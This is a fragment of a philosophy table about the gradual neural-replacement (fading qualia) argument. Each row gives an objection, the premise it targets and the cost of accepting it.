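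| Feeling could stop suddenly. | The continuity premise | Replacing one small part could end agony, and any cut-off looks arbitrary. |
| In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether the person feels anything. | The step from the continuity premise to a person with faded experience | The reply needs experience to depend on the whole brain at once, so it doesn't suit a naturalist who thinks hunger could go while sight remained. |
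| Joe doesn't really judge that his head is throbbing. | The step that makes him rational and attentive | Thinking depends on life as well as feeling, so a machine that reasoned perfectly well in conversation might have no thoughts. |
| Joe is badly wrong about his own pain. | The noticing premise | People could keep all their motives without the feelings, which makes it hard to say what feeling is for. |
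| The argument begs the question. | No particular premise | The charge succeeds only against versions that assume a duplicate is possible or that metabolism is irrelevant to feeling. It gives no reason to think that Ruth has stopped feeling shaky. |
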